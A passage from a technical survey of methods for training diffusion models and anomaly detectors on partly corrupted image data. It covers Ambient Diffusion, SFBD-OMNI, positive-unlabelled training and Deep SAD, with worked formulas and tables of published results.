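E[ X₀ | X_t = x ] = σ_t² / (σ_t² − σ_n²) · E[ X_n | X_t = x ] − σ_n² / (σ_t² − σ_n²) · x

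The identity holds because the variances of independent noise add. The total variance σ_t² is the sum of σ_n², from the noise already in the image, and σ_t² − σ_n², from the noise we add. Given the total noise on a pixel, the added noise accounts on average for a fraction (σ_t² − σ_n²) / σ_t² of it. Dividing a network's estimate of the added noise by this fraction therefore gives an estimate of the total noise.

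If a dataset has noise σ_n = 0.2 and we raise it to σ_t = 0.5, the variance rises from 0.04 to 0.25, so the noise we add accounts for 0.21, or 84% of the total. To estimate a pixel's clean value, we multiply the network's estimate of its value before we added noise by 0.25 / 0.21 = 1.19, then subtract 0.04 / 0.21 = 0.19 times its current value. For a pixel now at 0.9 that the network estimates was at 0.48, this gives 1.19 × 0.48 − 0.19 × 0.9 = 0.40. The network removed 0.42, which is 84% of the 0.50 difference between 0.9 and 0.40.

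The coefficients grow quickly as σ_t approaches σ_n. With σ_n = 0.2 and σ_t = 0.21, they are 10.8 and 9.8, so any error in the network's estimate is multiplied by nearly eleven. The identity does not apply when σ_t is below σ_n, because adding noise to an image cannot lower its noise level from 0.2 to 0.1.

This leads to a simple training rule. The algorithm draws a batch from both piles together. For a clean image, it picks any noise strength and trains in the ordinary way. For a noisy image, it picks only a strength above σ_n, adds the missing noise, and minimises

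‖ ((σ_t² − σ_n²) / σ_t²) · h(x_t, t) + (σ_n² / σ_t²) · x_t − x_n ‖²

At σ_t = 0.5 the missing noise has strength √0.21, or 0.46, and the loss trains 0.84 h + 0.16 x_t to match the image in the dataset. For the pixel above, 0.84 × 0.40 + 0.16 × 0.9 = 0.48, as it should be. A single network outputs the estimate of the clean image directly. It trains on noisy images only at steps where σ_t is above 0.2, and on clean images at all steps.

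A small clean set can be enough for the low steps because Gaussian noise hides a photograph's fine texture before its layout. Most of the contrast in a photograph lies in large shapes, while the noise is equally strong at every scale. The model can therefore learn layout, which varies greatly from picture to picture, from the noisy images. It has to learn texture from the clean images, but even a few of these contain many examples of it. FID, the measure used in these experiments, probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it is more sensitive to errors in structure than to errors in texture.

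### What more than 80 models showed

Daras, Cherapanamjeri and Daskalakis (2024), in *How Much Is a Noisy Image Worth?*, trained more than 80 models to measure how much the noisy images contribute. They used images of at most 64 × 64 pixels from CIFAR-10 (60,000 photographs of animals and vehicles), CelebA-HQ (30,000 faces) and ImageNet (about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories), and added the noise themselves. The table gives the FID (lower is better) for noise of strength 0.2.

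| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% clean | 1.99 | 2.40 | 1.41 |
| 100% noisy | 11.93 | 12.97 | 5.32 |
| 10% clean and nothing else | 17.30 | 11.92 | 10.57 |
| 10% clean and 90% noisy | 2.81 | 2.75 | 1.68 |

Training on only the few clean images or only the many corrupted ones gives a poor model, but training on both comes close to training on clean data. Repeated evaluations differ by at most 0.14, so random variation in the measurement doesn't explain the gaps. On ImageNet, the researchers lowered the score of the model trained on the mixture from 1.68 to 1.55 by training for longer, taking more sampling steps at low noise, and adding two other refinements.

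The figures for purely noisy data come from models trained with an extra consistency loss. A network trained only above σ_n has not learned to remove noise at lower strengths, and generating through those strengths anyway gives an FID of 60.73 on CIFAR-10. Stopping at σ_n and outputting the network's estimate of the clean image at that point gives 12.12. The consistency loss requires the network's estimate at one noise strength to equal the average of its own estimates at slightly lower strengths. It gives the 11.93 in the table, but it made training two to three times slower and took twice as many graphics cards. At a noise strength of 0.05, it improved much more on stopping early, lowering the FID from 4.53 to 2.82. The models trained on a mix of clean and noisy images didn't need this loss and took no more compute to train than a model trained on clean data.

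The benefit of the noisy images depends strongly on how few clean ones there are. These are the CIFAR-10 results at noise strength 0.2:

| Share of clean images | Clean images alone | Clean images plus noisy remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.07 | 2.06 |
| 70% | 2.20 | 2.14 |
| 50% | 2.40 | 2.24 |
| 30% | 3.99 | 2.42 |
| 10% | 17.30 | 2.81 |

Discarding the noisy images does little harm when half the data is clean, but it badly degrades the model when only a tenth is. Training on the full mix with 1% clean, or about 600 images, gave an FID of 3.53. Results worsen slowly until the clean share is very small, then sharply when no clean images remain.

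A careful user would probably get a better score than 17.30. A 2025 follow-up by some of the same researchers, discussed below, reached 8.79 by training on only the clean tenth of CIFAR-10. Its best results came after about a tenth of the usual amount of training, and a model that trains for too long on a few thousand images starts to memorise them. The mixture's 2.81 is still a large improvement on 8.79, but about half the size of the one in the table.

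Corrupted images become somewhat less useful as the noise gets stronger. With 10% of the images clean, the FID on CIFAR-10 was 2.17 at noise strength 0.05, 2.34 at 0.1, 2.81 at 0.2 and 3.56 at 0.4. On ImageNet, it was 1.51, 1.57 and 1.68 at the first three strengths. Stronger noise leaves a wider range of steps that the model can learn only from the clean images.

### How many noisy images replace a clean one

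Daras and colleagues turned these results into a price. Let a clean image be worth 1 and a noisy one c, and assume that a dataset's FID depends only on its total worth. On CIFAR-10, 90% of the clean images alone (2.07) beat a mixture of 30% clean and 70% noisy at strength 0.2 (2.42). Hence

0.9 ≥ 0.3 + 0.7c, which gives c ≤ 6/7

and at least 1.17 noisy images are needed to replace a clean one. Each pair of results gives another such inequality. The tightest ones put the price at 1.5 to 1.75 noisy images of strength 0.2 for one clean image. At strength 0.05, the price was 1.17 to 1.25 on CIFAR-10 and CelebA-HQ, and slightly lower on ImageNet.

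The researchers estimate that a clean image is worth 1.5 to 1.75 noisy ones on all three datasets, but their CIFAR-10 results contradict this. Half the clean images alone reached 2.40, which is better than the 2.81 of the mixture with 10% clean images. By the same reasoning, 0.5 ≥ 0.1 + 0.9c, so c is at most 0.44 and a clean image is worth at least 2.25 noisy ones. The same mixture beat 30% clean images alone (3.99), so a clean image is worth at most 4.5 noisy ones. The published range holds for the faces and for ImageNet. Someone budgeting for a small dataset should therefore expect noisy images to be worth less than the range implies.

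Counting a fixed number of noisy images as one clean image also fails when there are no clean images. If 1.75 noisy images equalled one clean image, training on ImageNet with noise on every image would be equivalent to training on 57% of ImageNet clean. Training on clean images alone gives an FID of 2.15 with half of ImageNet and 1.65 with 70%, so the expected FID would be about 2. The actual FID was 5.32, even with the consistency loss. The researchers therefore calculated this ratio only from mixtures with at least 10% clean images.

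They also proved a theorem about a simpler problem, which shows why clean and noisy data are useful in different ways. Suppose the true distribution consists of k points in a space of d dimensions, and each observation is one of these points plus Gaussian noise. Clean observations have noise of strength 1, and noisy ones have noise of strength σ. The task is to work out where the points are and how often each occurs. The best method first finds the k-dimensional subspace that contains the points, then locates the points within it.

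In the first stage, a noisy observation counts for 1/σ⁴ of a clean one, and in the second for only 1/σ^(4k−2). With σ = 2 and k = 5 points, that is 1/16 and 1/262,144. A large set of noisy observations can therefore handle the first stage, which is the one that gets harder as d grows. Clean observations are needed mostly for the second stage, so there can be far fewer of them than d. Without any clean observations, the number of noisy ones has to grow exponentially with k. These rates are provably the best any method can achieve.

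The theorem matches the pattern in the experiments but not the size of the effect. In the experiments, replacing a clean image took between one and five noisy ones, not thousands, presumably because photographs aren't isolated points and a good FID doesn't require recovering their exact positions. Daras and colleagues advise caution in applying the theorem to real data.

### When nobody knows what the corruption was

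Few corrupted datasets contain only Gaussian noise of known strength. *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (Daras, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to images with blur, compression damage or other faults that the user can't describe mathematically. The idea is that enough added noise hides almost any fault. Once a blurred photograph and a sharp one are both under heavy noise, nobody can tell them apart, so the blurred one can serve as training data at that noise level and above.

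The trusted set for this method holds both clean and corrupted images. A classifier trains on them at every noise strength and learns to output the probability that a noisy image was originally clean. With little noise, it separates the two groups easily and gives corrupted images a probability near 0. As the noise grows, its output for them rises towards 0.5, which is a guess. The researchers set a threshold of 0.45 and looked for the noise strength at which the average output crosses it.

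In their worked example, the researchers blurred photographs slightly, using a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 0.6. The classifier's output crossed 0.45 at a noise strength of 1.64. The algorithm adds noise of that strength to each blurred image, then treats the result as an image with known Gaussian noise, using the same identity as before with σ_n = 1.64. To train at σ_t = 2, for example, it adds further noise of strength 1.14 and uses coefficients of 3.05 and 2.05. In practice, the researchers use an image only at strengths at least 15% above its own, where the first coefficient is no more than 4.

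The classifier can also assign a separate strength to each image, which is useful when the corruption varies between images or when some images in the corrupted set are clean. In the main test, 10% of CIFAR-10 was clean and 90% was blurred. Training on only the clean images gave an FID of 8.79.

| Blur | All images treated as clean | One noise strength for all blurred images | A noise strength per image |
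|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.47 | 2.47 | 2.44 |
| 0.8 | 28.26 | 6.66 | 6.00 |
| 1.0 | 45.32 | 6.95 | 6.16 |

With the mildest blur, the method does no better than treating the damaged images as clean, since they are nearly as good as clean ones. With heavier blur, treating them as clean badly harms the results, but the classifier makes them useful, improving the score from 8.79 with the clean tenth alone to about 6. This gain is much smaller than the gain from images with Gaussian noise of strength 0.2, because blurred images are used only at high noise strengths. Images damaged by JPEG compression gave scores between 4.72 and 6.67, depending on the severity. On FFHQ, a collection of faces, the clean tenth alone scored 5.12, and adding images with a blur of 0.8 improved this only to 4.95.

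These results depended on a good classifier. In the main experiments, the classifier was trained on equal numbers of clean and corrupted images, which gave an FID of 5.34 at a blur of 0.6. When it was trained only on the dataset itself, with nine corrupted images for every clean one, the FID was 6.04. That setup is more realistic for a user with few clean images, and its FID is still better than 8.79.

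### Why masks and colour shifts are harder

Blur suits the method because it removes only fine detail, which noise hides first. Other kinds of damage change large areas of the image, and those changes can still be detected under much more noise. Suppose a fault adds 0.1 to the red value of every pixel in a 32 × 32 picture. In a single pixel, noise of strength 1.64 is sixteen times larger than the shift. But the average over all 1,024 pixels has noise of only 1.64 / 32 = 0.05, so the shift is about twice as large as the noise. The classifier can't be certain about a single picture, because some undamaged pictures are red too, but the difference remains detectable over a whole dataset.

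The black squares from the clothing experiment would be a worse case. A six-by-six-pixel square over a garment of brightness 0.6 lowers the average in that area by 0.6, while noise of strength 1.64 varies that average by only 0.27. Making the difference a quarter as large as the noise would take a noise strength of about 14, at which little of the garment is visible either. Daras and colleagues found the same with masked images, which needed far more noise than blurred ones before they became usable. In the extreme, the required noise is so strong that the image contributes nothing, which amounts to discarding it. Systematic errors such as lines, squares and watermarks are therefore hard for this method, as they were for the VAEs. The researchers leave open whether a different training strategy would work better for masks.

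The method also never removes the bias completely, because adding noise makes corrupted images nearly, but not fully, indistinguishable from clean ones. The researchers proved that noise of strength σ reduces the total variation distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, by a factor of at least 2σ / D, where D is the largest distance between any two possible items. For a single pixel with values between 0 and 1, noise of strength 1.64 cuts the total variation distance to less than a third. But for a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels, D is about 55, so the formula guarantees no reduction until σ exceeds 28. The theorem therefore explains why noise helps, but the classifier is still needed to determine how much is enough.

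A second technique uses images at low noise strengths. To remove a little noise from a pixel, a network needs to see only its immediate surroundings, so a small patch from an unrelated image can teach texture if it looks like a patch from the right kind of image. Another classifier, which sees only patches, finds the highest noise strength at which this is safe. In one test, the researchers added cat pictures to a tenth of a collection of dog pictures, and the FID for dogs fell from 12.08 to 8.92. An image can thus be useful at high and low noise strengths but not in between. For images with local damage, such as a line across a shirt, the intact patches could in principle supply texture in the same way. The researchers plan to assign noise strengths to patches instead of whole images, but haven't yet.

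They also tested datasets that had not been deliberately corrupted. On ImageNet, they ranked the images by an automatic quality score and used the best 10% as the good set and the rest as the bad set. The largest model's FID improved from 2.88 to 2.78 against images outside the training set and stayed at 1.91 against the training set. For a text-to-image model, they used 10.7 million pictures from an outdated generator only at noise strengths above 2, a value they picked by hand. The FID fell from 12.37 to 10.61. The usual alternative, training on everything and then fine-tuning on the best images, reached 10.27 but produced less varied pictures.

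### Repairing the images and training on the repairs

Another approach uses the current model to repair all the corrupted images, trains on the repairs, and repeats, rather than limiting when a noisy image takes part in training. *Stochastic Forward–Backward Deconvolution* (SFBD; Lu, Wu and Yu, 2025) first trains a diffusion model on the small clean set alone. It then denoises each image that has known Gaussian noise, starting at that image's own noise strength and running down to 0, to get a plausible clean version. The model trains on these versions and then produces better ones from the original noisy images.

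The researchers argue that a clean set is necessary. Recovering a distribution from noisy samples is an old statistical problem called deconvolution, and for Gaussian noise the best achievable error shrinks only as 1 / (log n)² with n samples. To cut the error to a quarter, log n must double, so n must be squared, from 60,000 noisy images to 3.6 billion. With clean samples, the error shrinks as n^(−4/5), so increasing 60,000 images to about 340,000 would be enough. They proved this for one-dimensional data, which was enough to show the difficulty.

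On CIFAR-10, SFBD reached an FID of 6.31 with 4% of the images clean and 3.58 with 10%. These figures don't show whether it is better than Ambient Diffusion, because FID also depends on the noise strength, the network and the length of training. Lu and colleagues suggest starting from a similar dataset when no suitable clean images are available.

The cycle of repair and retraining is a form of expectation–maximisation, a general method for fitting models with unobserved quantities. One step uses the current model to estimate the clean images, and the other refits the model to those estimates. Bai and colleagues applied this method to diffusion models in 2024 under the name EMDiffusion. The cycle can get stuck if the first model is poor, because each round of repairs then reflects the model's mistakes.

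*SFBD-OMNI* (Lu, Yu and Lo, 2025) generalised the cycle to any corruption that the user can simulate. The user needs only a program that takes a clean image and returns a damaged one, not a formula for the corruption. The algorithm runs this program on its current estimates of the clean images and trains a network to recover each estimate from its damaged version. It then applies the network to the real corrupted images to get new estimates. The Clean Subspace VAE had to learn repair indirectly because it lacked such pairs of damaged and clean images. *SFBD-OMNI* can create them only because the user already knows how the damage arises.

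Some corruptions can't be undone even with unlimited corrupted data. If every picture of a face has been converted to grey, many different distributions of hair and skin colour could have produced the same grey pictures. Lu and colleagues call a corruption identifiable if no two clean distributions lead to the same corrupted one. Gaussian noise and the random removal of individual pixels are identifiable, but conversion to grey and Gaussian blur are not. For non-identifiable corruptions, they keep the clean images in the training mix throughout, weighted 20% against 80% for the current estimates, so that the model converges to the distribution closest to the clean examples.

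All the methods in the next table had 50 clean images, which is 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set and 0.03% of CelebA, a larger dataset of faces. The help they had differed only in the consistency of their starting images. The noise had strength 0.2, and the masks removed 60% of the pixels at random.

| Corruption | Identifiable? | EMDiffusion | SFBD-OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random missing pixels, CIFAR-10 | yes | 21.08 | 21.31 |
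| Gaussian noise, CIFAR-10 | yes | 86.47 | 10.81 |
| Grey, CIFAR-10 | no | 115.11 | 32.61 |
| Blur, CelebA | no | 91.89 | 11.60 |
| Grey, CelebA | no | 59.04 | 11.85 |

The original SFBD, which handles only Gaussian noise, scored 13.53 on the second row. SFBD-OMNI performs far better than the other methods wherever the corruption isn't identifiable, and about as well as EMDiffusion for missing pixels. Putting too much weight on the 50 clean images makes the results worse, and removing those images when the corruption isn't identifiable makes the results much worse. Training took about five days on CIFAR-10 and eight on CelebA, with one to four graphics cards. A variant that replaces only a few of the repairs at a time saved a day or two.

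Without any clean images, SFBD-OMNI's FID on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise stalled at 80.37, compared with 10.81 when it had 50. Lu and colleagues conclude that relying on corrupted samples alone is impractical, but Daras and colleagues had already reached 12.12 on CIFAR-10 with no clean images, at the same stated noise strength, by stopping the denoising early. The 80.37 is therefore mainly due to SFBD-OMNI's cycle starting from an untrained model, whose first repairs are useless. By the same comparison, 50 clean images add little for a method that doesn't depend on its own early repairs, whereas about 600 brought Ambient Diffusion's FID down to 3.53.

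The test for identifiability also assumes that every image in the corrupted set went through the same process. In many real datasets only some did, which makes the problem easier. Suppose a fault turned 35% of a collection grey, and 26% of all the images are recognisably red. The red images must all come from the unaffected 65%, so 40% of the originals were red. This calculation is valid only if the fault affected images at random and not, for instance, mostly red ones.

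### From a model of clean data to a repair

These methods mainly produce a model that generates new clean images, and restoring a particular image takes another step. For Gaussian noise, that step is easy, because the user can start the denoising process from the corrupted image instead of from pure noise. The user can take the network's single estimate at the image's own noise strength, which is the average of all the plausible originals, so it has the lowest expected squared error but looks smooth. Alternatively, the user can run the process down to zero noise, adding fresh random noise at each step as SFBD does, which draws one plausible original at random, with sharp detail.

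These choices favour different measures. If the model is exact, one random draw has twice the expected squared error of the average, since the draw and the true image deviate from the average independently and by the same expected squared amount. The random draw would therefore score worse on SMSE, the error measure in the VAE experiments, but better on FID because it is sharper. SFBD-OMNI computes its FID on repaired versions of corrupted images. But FID doesn't compare each repair with its original, so even with an FID of 11.85 for grey faces, any one person's hair may be the wrong colour.

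For other kinds of damage, repair needs information that training may not have required. Ambient Diffusion Omni learns from blurred images without any information about the blur, so the resulting model has no method for removing it. A user would have to describe the damage, for example by marking the pixels under a line, and then have the model fill them in to match the rest of the image. SFBD-OMNI's network can repair images directly, but only for the corruption that the user simulated. Lu and colleagues also tried it on satellite pictures and magnetic resonance scans, but visible artefacts remained. They expect that repairs good enough for practical use would require knowledge of the specific field.

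None of these methods for Gaussian noise detects corrupted images. The user has to tell the algorithm which images are corrupted and how strongly. If a noisy image is labelled clean, it is used in training at low noise strengths, and the network learns to treat its noise as texture. Only 180 of the 54,000 clothing pictures had labels, so someone would first have to find the other damaged ones. Ambient Diffusion Omni comes closer to detection, since it trains a classifier on labelled clean and corrupted images and uses it to assign a noise strength to every image. An image that needs almost no added noise is probably clean, so the assigned strengths could serve as a detection score. The published experiments use them only to decide how to train on each image.

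## When only corrupted examples are labelled

The Clean Subspace VAE and most of the diffusion methods above rely on a few items that a person has labelled as clean. If people have only kept the faulty items they found, as when a factory saves its rejected parts, the trusted set contains only corrupted items, and the rest of the data is an unlabelled mixture of clean and corrupted ones.

The mixture contains more outliers of the same sort as the labelled ones. If a model is trained to fit the mixture well and the labelled outliers badly, as though the mixture were clean, fitting the unlabelled outliers undoes part of what it learns from the labels. Positive-unlabelled learning, which du Plessis, Kiryo and others developed for classifiers between 2014 and 2017, corrects for this. The "positives" are the labelled items, here the corrupted ones.

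### Subtracting the corrupted share

Let β be the corruption level of the unlabelled data, and let L be a model's average loss on a group of items. If the labelled outliers are typical of the hidden ones, then

L_mix = (1 − β) L_clean + β L_bad

and therefore

L_clean = (L_mix − β L_bad) / (1 − β)

The unlabelled data give L_mix and the labelled outliers give L_bad, so we can calculate the average loss on clean data without knowing which items are clean.

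Suppose β is 0.2, and the model's loss is 1 on clean items and 3 on corrupted ones. The mixture's loss is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, and the formula correctly gives the clean loss, (1.4 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 1. Guessing β = 0.1 instead gives (1.4 − 0.3) / 0.9 = 1.22. Guessing 0.3 gives 0.71, and guessing 0.5 gives −0.2, which is impossible for a squared error.

In general, if the user assumes b when the truth is β, the estimate is off by

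((β − b) / (1 − b)) × (L_bad − L_clean)

The first factor shows how a wrong guess affects training. With b = 0.1 it is 0.11, so the model trains as if 11% of its data were corrupted, down from 20%. With b = 0.3 it is −0.14, so corrupted items have a negative weight, and training pushes the model away from them and from any clean items that resemble them.

A small trusted set gives only a rough estimate of L_bad, which adds a second error. The formula multiplies that error by β / (1 − β), which is 0.11 when 10% of the data are corrupted and 0.82 when 45% are. The correction is therefore least reliable with few labels and heavy corruption.

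### Positive-unlabelled diffusion

*Positive-Unlabeled Diffusion Models for Preventing Sensitive Data Generation* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) builds this correction into the training of a diffusion model, to stop the model from generating unwanted pictures scattered through its training data.

The usual diffusion loss on item x, ℓ(x), is the squared error of the model's noise predictions, averaged over noise strengths. Training lowers ℓ for items the model should learn to generate. Raising it for the others is harder, because ℓ has no upper limit and a network can keep increasing it until the model is ruined. Takahashi and colleagues therefore treat e^(−ℓ) as the probability that an item is clean. The standard classification loss is then ℓ for a clean item and −ln(1 − e^(−ℓ)) for a corrupted one. The corrupted-item loss is 2.35 when ℓ is 0.1, 0.46 when ℓ is 1 and 0.05 when ℓ is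 3, so it heavily penalizes corrupted items that the model reproduces well and barely penalizes those it reproduces badly.

The full training loss is the identity multiplied through by 1 − β, plus the term for the labelled outliers:

β · mean_bad[ −ln(1 − e^(−ℓ)) ] + max( 0, mean_mix[ℓ] − β · mean_bad[ℓ] )

The maximum with 0 guards against memorisation. A large network can learn to predict badly on the particular outliers in the trusted set while still fitting the hidden ones. In the example above, if it raised the loss on the labelled outliers to 10 and changed nothing else, the bracket would fall to 1.4 − 2 = −0.6. When the bracket is negative, the algorithm takes steps that raise it back to at least 0.

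Takahashi and colleagues ran their tests on CIFAR-10, CelebA, MNIST (handwritten digits) and STL10 (animals and vehicles, like CIFAR-10). They split each dataset into two categories and called one unwanted. The unlabelled data held ten wanted pictures for every unwanted one, a corruption level of 9.1%. The trusted set had as many pictures as there were unwanted ones in the unlabelled data: 2,500 for MNIST, 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 200 each for CelebA and STL10. They set β to 0.1 throughout and used a separate classifier to count the unwanted pictures that each model generated.

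| Wanted pictures | Unwanted share, ordinary training | Unwanted share, positive-unlabelled | FID, ordinary | FID, positive-unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even digits | 9.6% | 2.2% | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, odd digits | 10.0% | 2.5% | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10, vehicles | 23.8% | 15.8% | 34.4 | 32.5 |
| CIFAR-10, animals | 8.3% | 3.3% | 34.4 | 39.6 |
| STL10, vehicles | 17.6% | 5.6% | 122.8 | 120.6 |
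| STL10, animals | 14.2% | 5.3% | 136.0 | 149.8 |
| CIFAR-10, vehicles (fine-tuned) | 25.9% | 14.2% | 26.7 | 19.0 |
| CIFAR-10, animals (fine-tuned) | 12.4% | 4.6% | 20.3 | 19.4 |
| CelebA, men (fine-tuned) | 13.4% | 2.7% | 43.8 | 46.9 |
| CelebA, women (fine-tuned) | 9.5% | 5.8% | 30.5 | 39.1 |

The method reduced the unwanted share in every test, usually by half or more. The other baseline, which used the same labels but treated the unlabelled data as clean, always stayed within about two percentage points of ordinary training. So the gain comes from the correction, not just from having labels.

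Takahashi and colleagues' claim that image quality doesn't suffer is too generous, because FID rose in six of the ten tests, by 41% and 69% on the digits. They computed FID against wanted pictures only, so removing the unwanted ones should have lowered it. Some of the shares are also hard to interpret. A model trained on 9% animals should not produce 24% animals, and with an FID of 34 the classifier was probably mislabelling some malformed vehicles as animals.

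Overestimating β did less harm than the arithmetic might suggest. In fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 vehicles, the share of unwanted images and FID were both best with β between 0.15 and 0.20, about twice the true value. For animals, the unwanted share was lowest at 0.2, but FID was best at or below the true value. A β that is somewhat too high makes the model avoid the outliers more strongly, which reduces quality for some data. Established methods can estimate β from the two datasets, but the researchers didn't use one here.

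They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model, on 64 pictures of middle-aged men mixed with 16 of one film actor, with 20 more pictures of the actor as the trusted set. When asked for a middle-aged man, the model produced the actor 20% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 1% of the time with the new method. But the new method used one tenth the learning rate, so its model may have changed less from the original, which may explain part of the difference. Training diverged with the maximum in the loss, so they replaced the maximum with an absolute value.

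None of these tests varied the number of labels, and none had more than 20% of the data corrupted. They all removed whole categories of picture, not damage, so they don't show how the method handles a watermark or a dead row of pixels. As with removing the outliers, the model will seldom generate content that appears mostly in damaged pictures, because the identity recovers the distribution of the uncorrupted items.

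### Deep SAD: using the labels for detection alone

For users who need only to find outliers, the standard method is Deep SAD, which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, built on their earlier label-free Deep SVDD. It has no decoder and generates nothing. A network φ maps each item to a point, and training pulls the points of unlabelled items towards a fixed centre c. The item's score is its distance from c. With n unlabelled and m labelled items, the loss is

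(1 / (n + m)) · { Σ_unlabelled ‖φ(x) − c‖² + η · Σ_labelled ( ‖φ(x) − c‖² )^y }

plus weight decay, where y is 1 for a labelled inlier and −1 for a labelled outlier. An outlier's term is thus the inverse of its squared distance. At a squared distance of 0.25 it costs 4, and at a squared distance of 4 it costs 0.25, so the network moves outliers away from the centre. The researchers first tried the negative squared distance, which has no lower limit, and training diverged. They start φ from a trained encoder and set c to the average of its outputs. They also leave the constant terms out of the network's layers, since with them it could send every item to c.

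In the tests, one class of pictures counted as normal and the other nine as outliers, so again there was nothing to repair. The labelled examples all came from one outlier class, while the test included all nine. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over 90 combinations of classes.

| Labelled share of training data | Outliers hidden in the unlabelled data | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
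| none | none | 0.928 | 0.892 | 0.609 |
| 1% | none | 0.964 | 0.900 | 0.726 |
| 5% | none | 0.967 | 0.905 | 0.779 |
| 20% | none | 0.969 | 0.910 | 0.819 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.935 | 0.815 | 0.740 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.912 | 0.782 | 0.718 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.866 | 0.748 | 0.685 |

On CIFAR-10, the first 1% of labels (about 50 images) gives more than half of the total gain. M2, the VAE with a yes-or-no label, stayed close to chance with the same labels (0.50 to 0.53) because its classifier learns to recognise the labelled class, not outliers in general.

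Outliers hidden in the unlabelled data remove much of the gain from labels. With 5% labelled and 10% contamination, Deep SAD does worse on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST than its label-free version does on clean data. At 20% contamination on Fashion-MNIST, an isolation forest without labels scored 0.884 against Deep SAD's 0.748. Deep SAD is weak here because its loss pulls every unlabelled item towards the centre, including the outliers.

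### Methods that have overtaken Deep SAD

*Deep Positive-Unlabeled Anomaly Detection for Contaminated Unlabeled Data* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2024), the same group's predecessor to the diffusion method, applies the identity to two detectors, an autoencoder and Deep SVDD. Each training set had 4,500 normal pictures, 250 unlabelled outliers and 250 labelled ones. The Deep SVDD version had a higher AUROC than Deep SAD on all eight image datasets, by 0.02 to 0.10 (for example, 0.803 against 0.726 on CIFAR-10). The autoencoder version was less consistent and reached only 0.667 on CIFAR-10.

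The strongest competing method was SOEL (Li et al., 2023), which alternates between guessing which unlabelled items are outliers and retraining on those guesses. Like the new method, it beat Deep SAD on every dataset. The new method beat SOEL by 0.001 to 0.04. A wrong corruption level hurt SOEL's results more than the new method's, because SOEL uses that number to set how many items it treats as outliers, whereas in the identity the number only changes a weight.

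The researchers accidentally tested a wrong value of β. They set it to 0.1 because 10% of the whole training set were outliers, but the identity uses the share within the unlabelled part, which is 250 out of 4,750, or 5.3%. Performance on most datasets peaked around 0.1, so a setting of about twice the true share worked well, as it did with the diffusion model.

One baseline in the 2024 paper trained an autoencoder to reconstruct the labelled outliers badly, without the correction, and scored almost exactly the same as an autoencoder trained without labels. Takahashi and colleagues attribute this to the hidden outliers. Another reason may be that the reconstruction error ℓ is the length of the difference between a picture and its reconstruction, taken over all pixels. If each of 1,024 pixels is off by 0.1, ℓ is 3.2 and the loss term for labelled outliers, −ln(1 − e^(−ℓ)), is already down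 to 0.04, so the labels have almost no effect on training. The subtracted term in the identity does not shrink as the error grows.

Two other papers report improvements on Deep SAD. The method in *ESAD* (2020) lost the least accuracy as contamination grew in the same test scenarios. The method in *Anomaly detection with semi-supervised classification based on risk estimators* (2023) learns from labels for both normal examples and outliers. It matched Deep SAD on CIFAR-10 when 1% of the data were outliers and outperformed it as that share rose, but Deep SAD remained the best on MNIST unless outliers or labels were plentiful.

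### Ten labelled defects per category

Das and Bhuyan (2026), in *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination*, trained a detector on photographs of industrial products with ten labelled defects per category. They tested it on MVTec and VisA, a similar collection with 12 product categories. They also made artificial defects by pasting irregular patches of unrelated texture onto the training images. During training, they gave less weight to images with unusually high loss, since these may be unlabelled defects.

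The detector combines three cues. The first is the average of the highest tenth of the image's patch scores, expressed as a deviation from a reference distribution for normal images. The second is a classifier's uncertainty, and the third comes from a map of suspected defect pixels. The table shows the AUROC for whole images at two corruption levels.

| Method | MVTec, 10% | MVTec, 20% | VisA, 10% | VisA, 20% |
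|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-cue, ten labelled defects | 0.957 | 0.929 | 0.908 | 0.874 |
| Adaptive deviation learning | 0.924 | 0.873 | 0.845 | 0.807 |
| DestSeg | 0.928 | 0.857 | 0.830 | 0.803 |
| PatchCore | 0.805 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.656 |

The rivals are designed to work without real labelled defects. Das and Bhuyan extended adaptive deviation learning, a method from 2025. Alone, the new detector's deviation cue scored 0.941 on MVTec and 0.898 on VisA at 10% corruption, so the ten labels probably account for about half of the improvement on MVTec and most of it on VisA. The uncertainty cue adds little and scored only 0.622 alone on MVTec. Its design is odd, because a classifier is most uncertain when it gives an image a 50% chance of being defective, and its uncertainty is almost zero when it is sure of a defect. The new detector was worse than some rivals at locating defects on VisA,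 with a pixel AUROC of 0.858 against 0.960 for the best rival.

Das and Bhuyan made the hidden outliers by adding strong Gaussian noise to defective test images. Such images are probably easier to detect by their loss than an ordinary photograph with an overlooked scratch, so contamination in a real factory could do more harm. They also drew the ten labelled defects at random from the test images, so these were typical of the defects the detector had to find. Defects that people collect as they come across them may not be typical.

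### Labels can worsen the detection of other errors

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, measured how detection changes when the labelled outliers are not typical. They trained Deep SAD on 6,000 pictures of tops from Fashion-MNIST and 600 labelled outliers, set the threshold so that it flagged 5% of the tops, and recorded the share of each other kind of clothing that it flagged. The unlabelled data contained no outliers, so contamination did not affect the results. The first column of results is for Deep SVDD, which uses no labels.

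| Kind of clothing | No labels | 600 shirts labelled | 600 sneakers labelled | 300 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Pullover | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Coat | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| Dress | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Bag | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Trousers | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Boot | 0.92 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Sandal | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
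| Sneaker | 0.55 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

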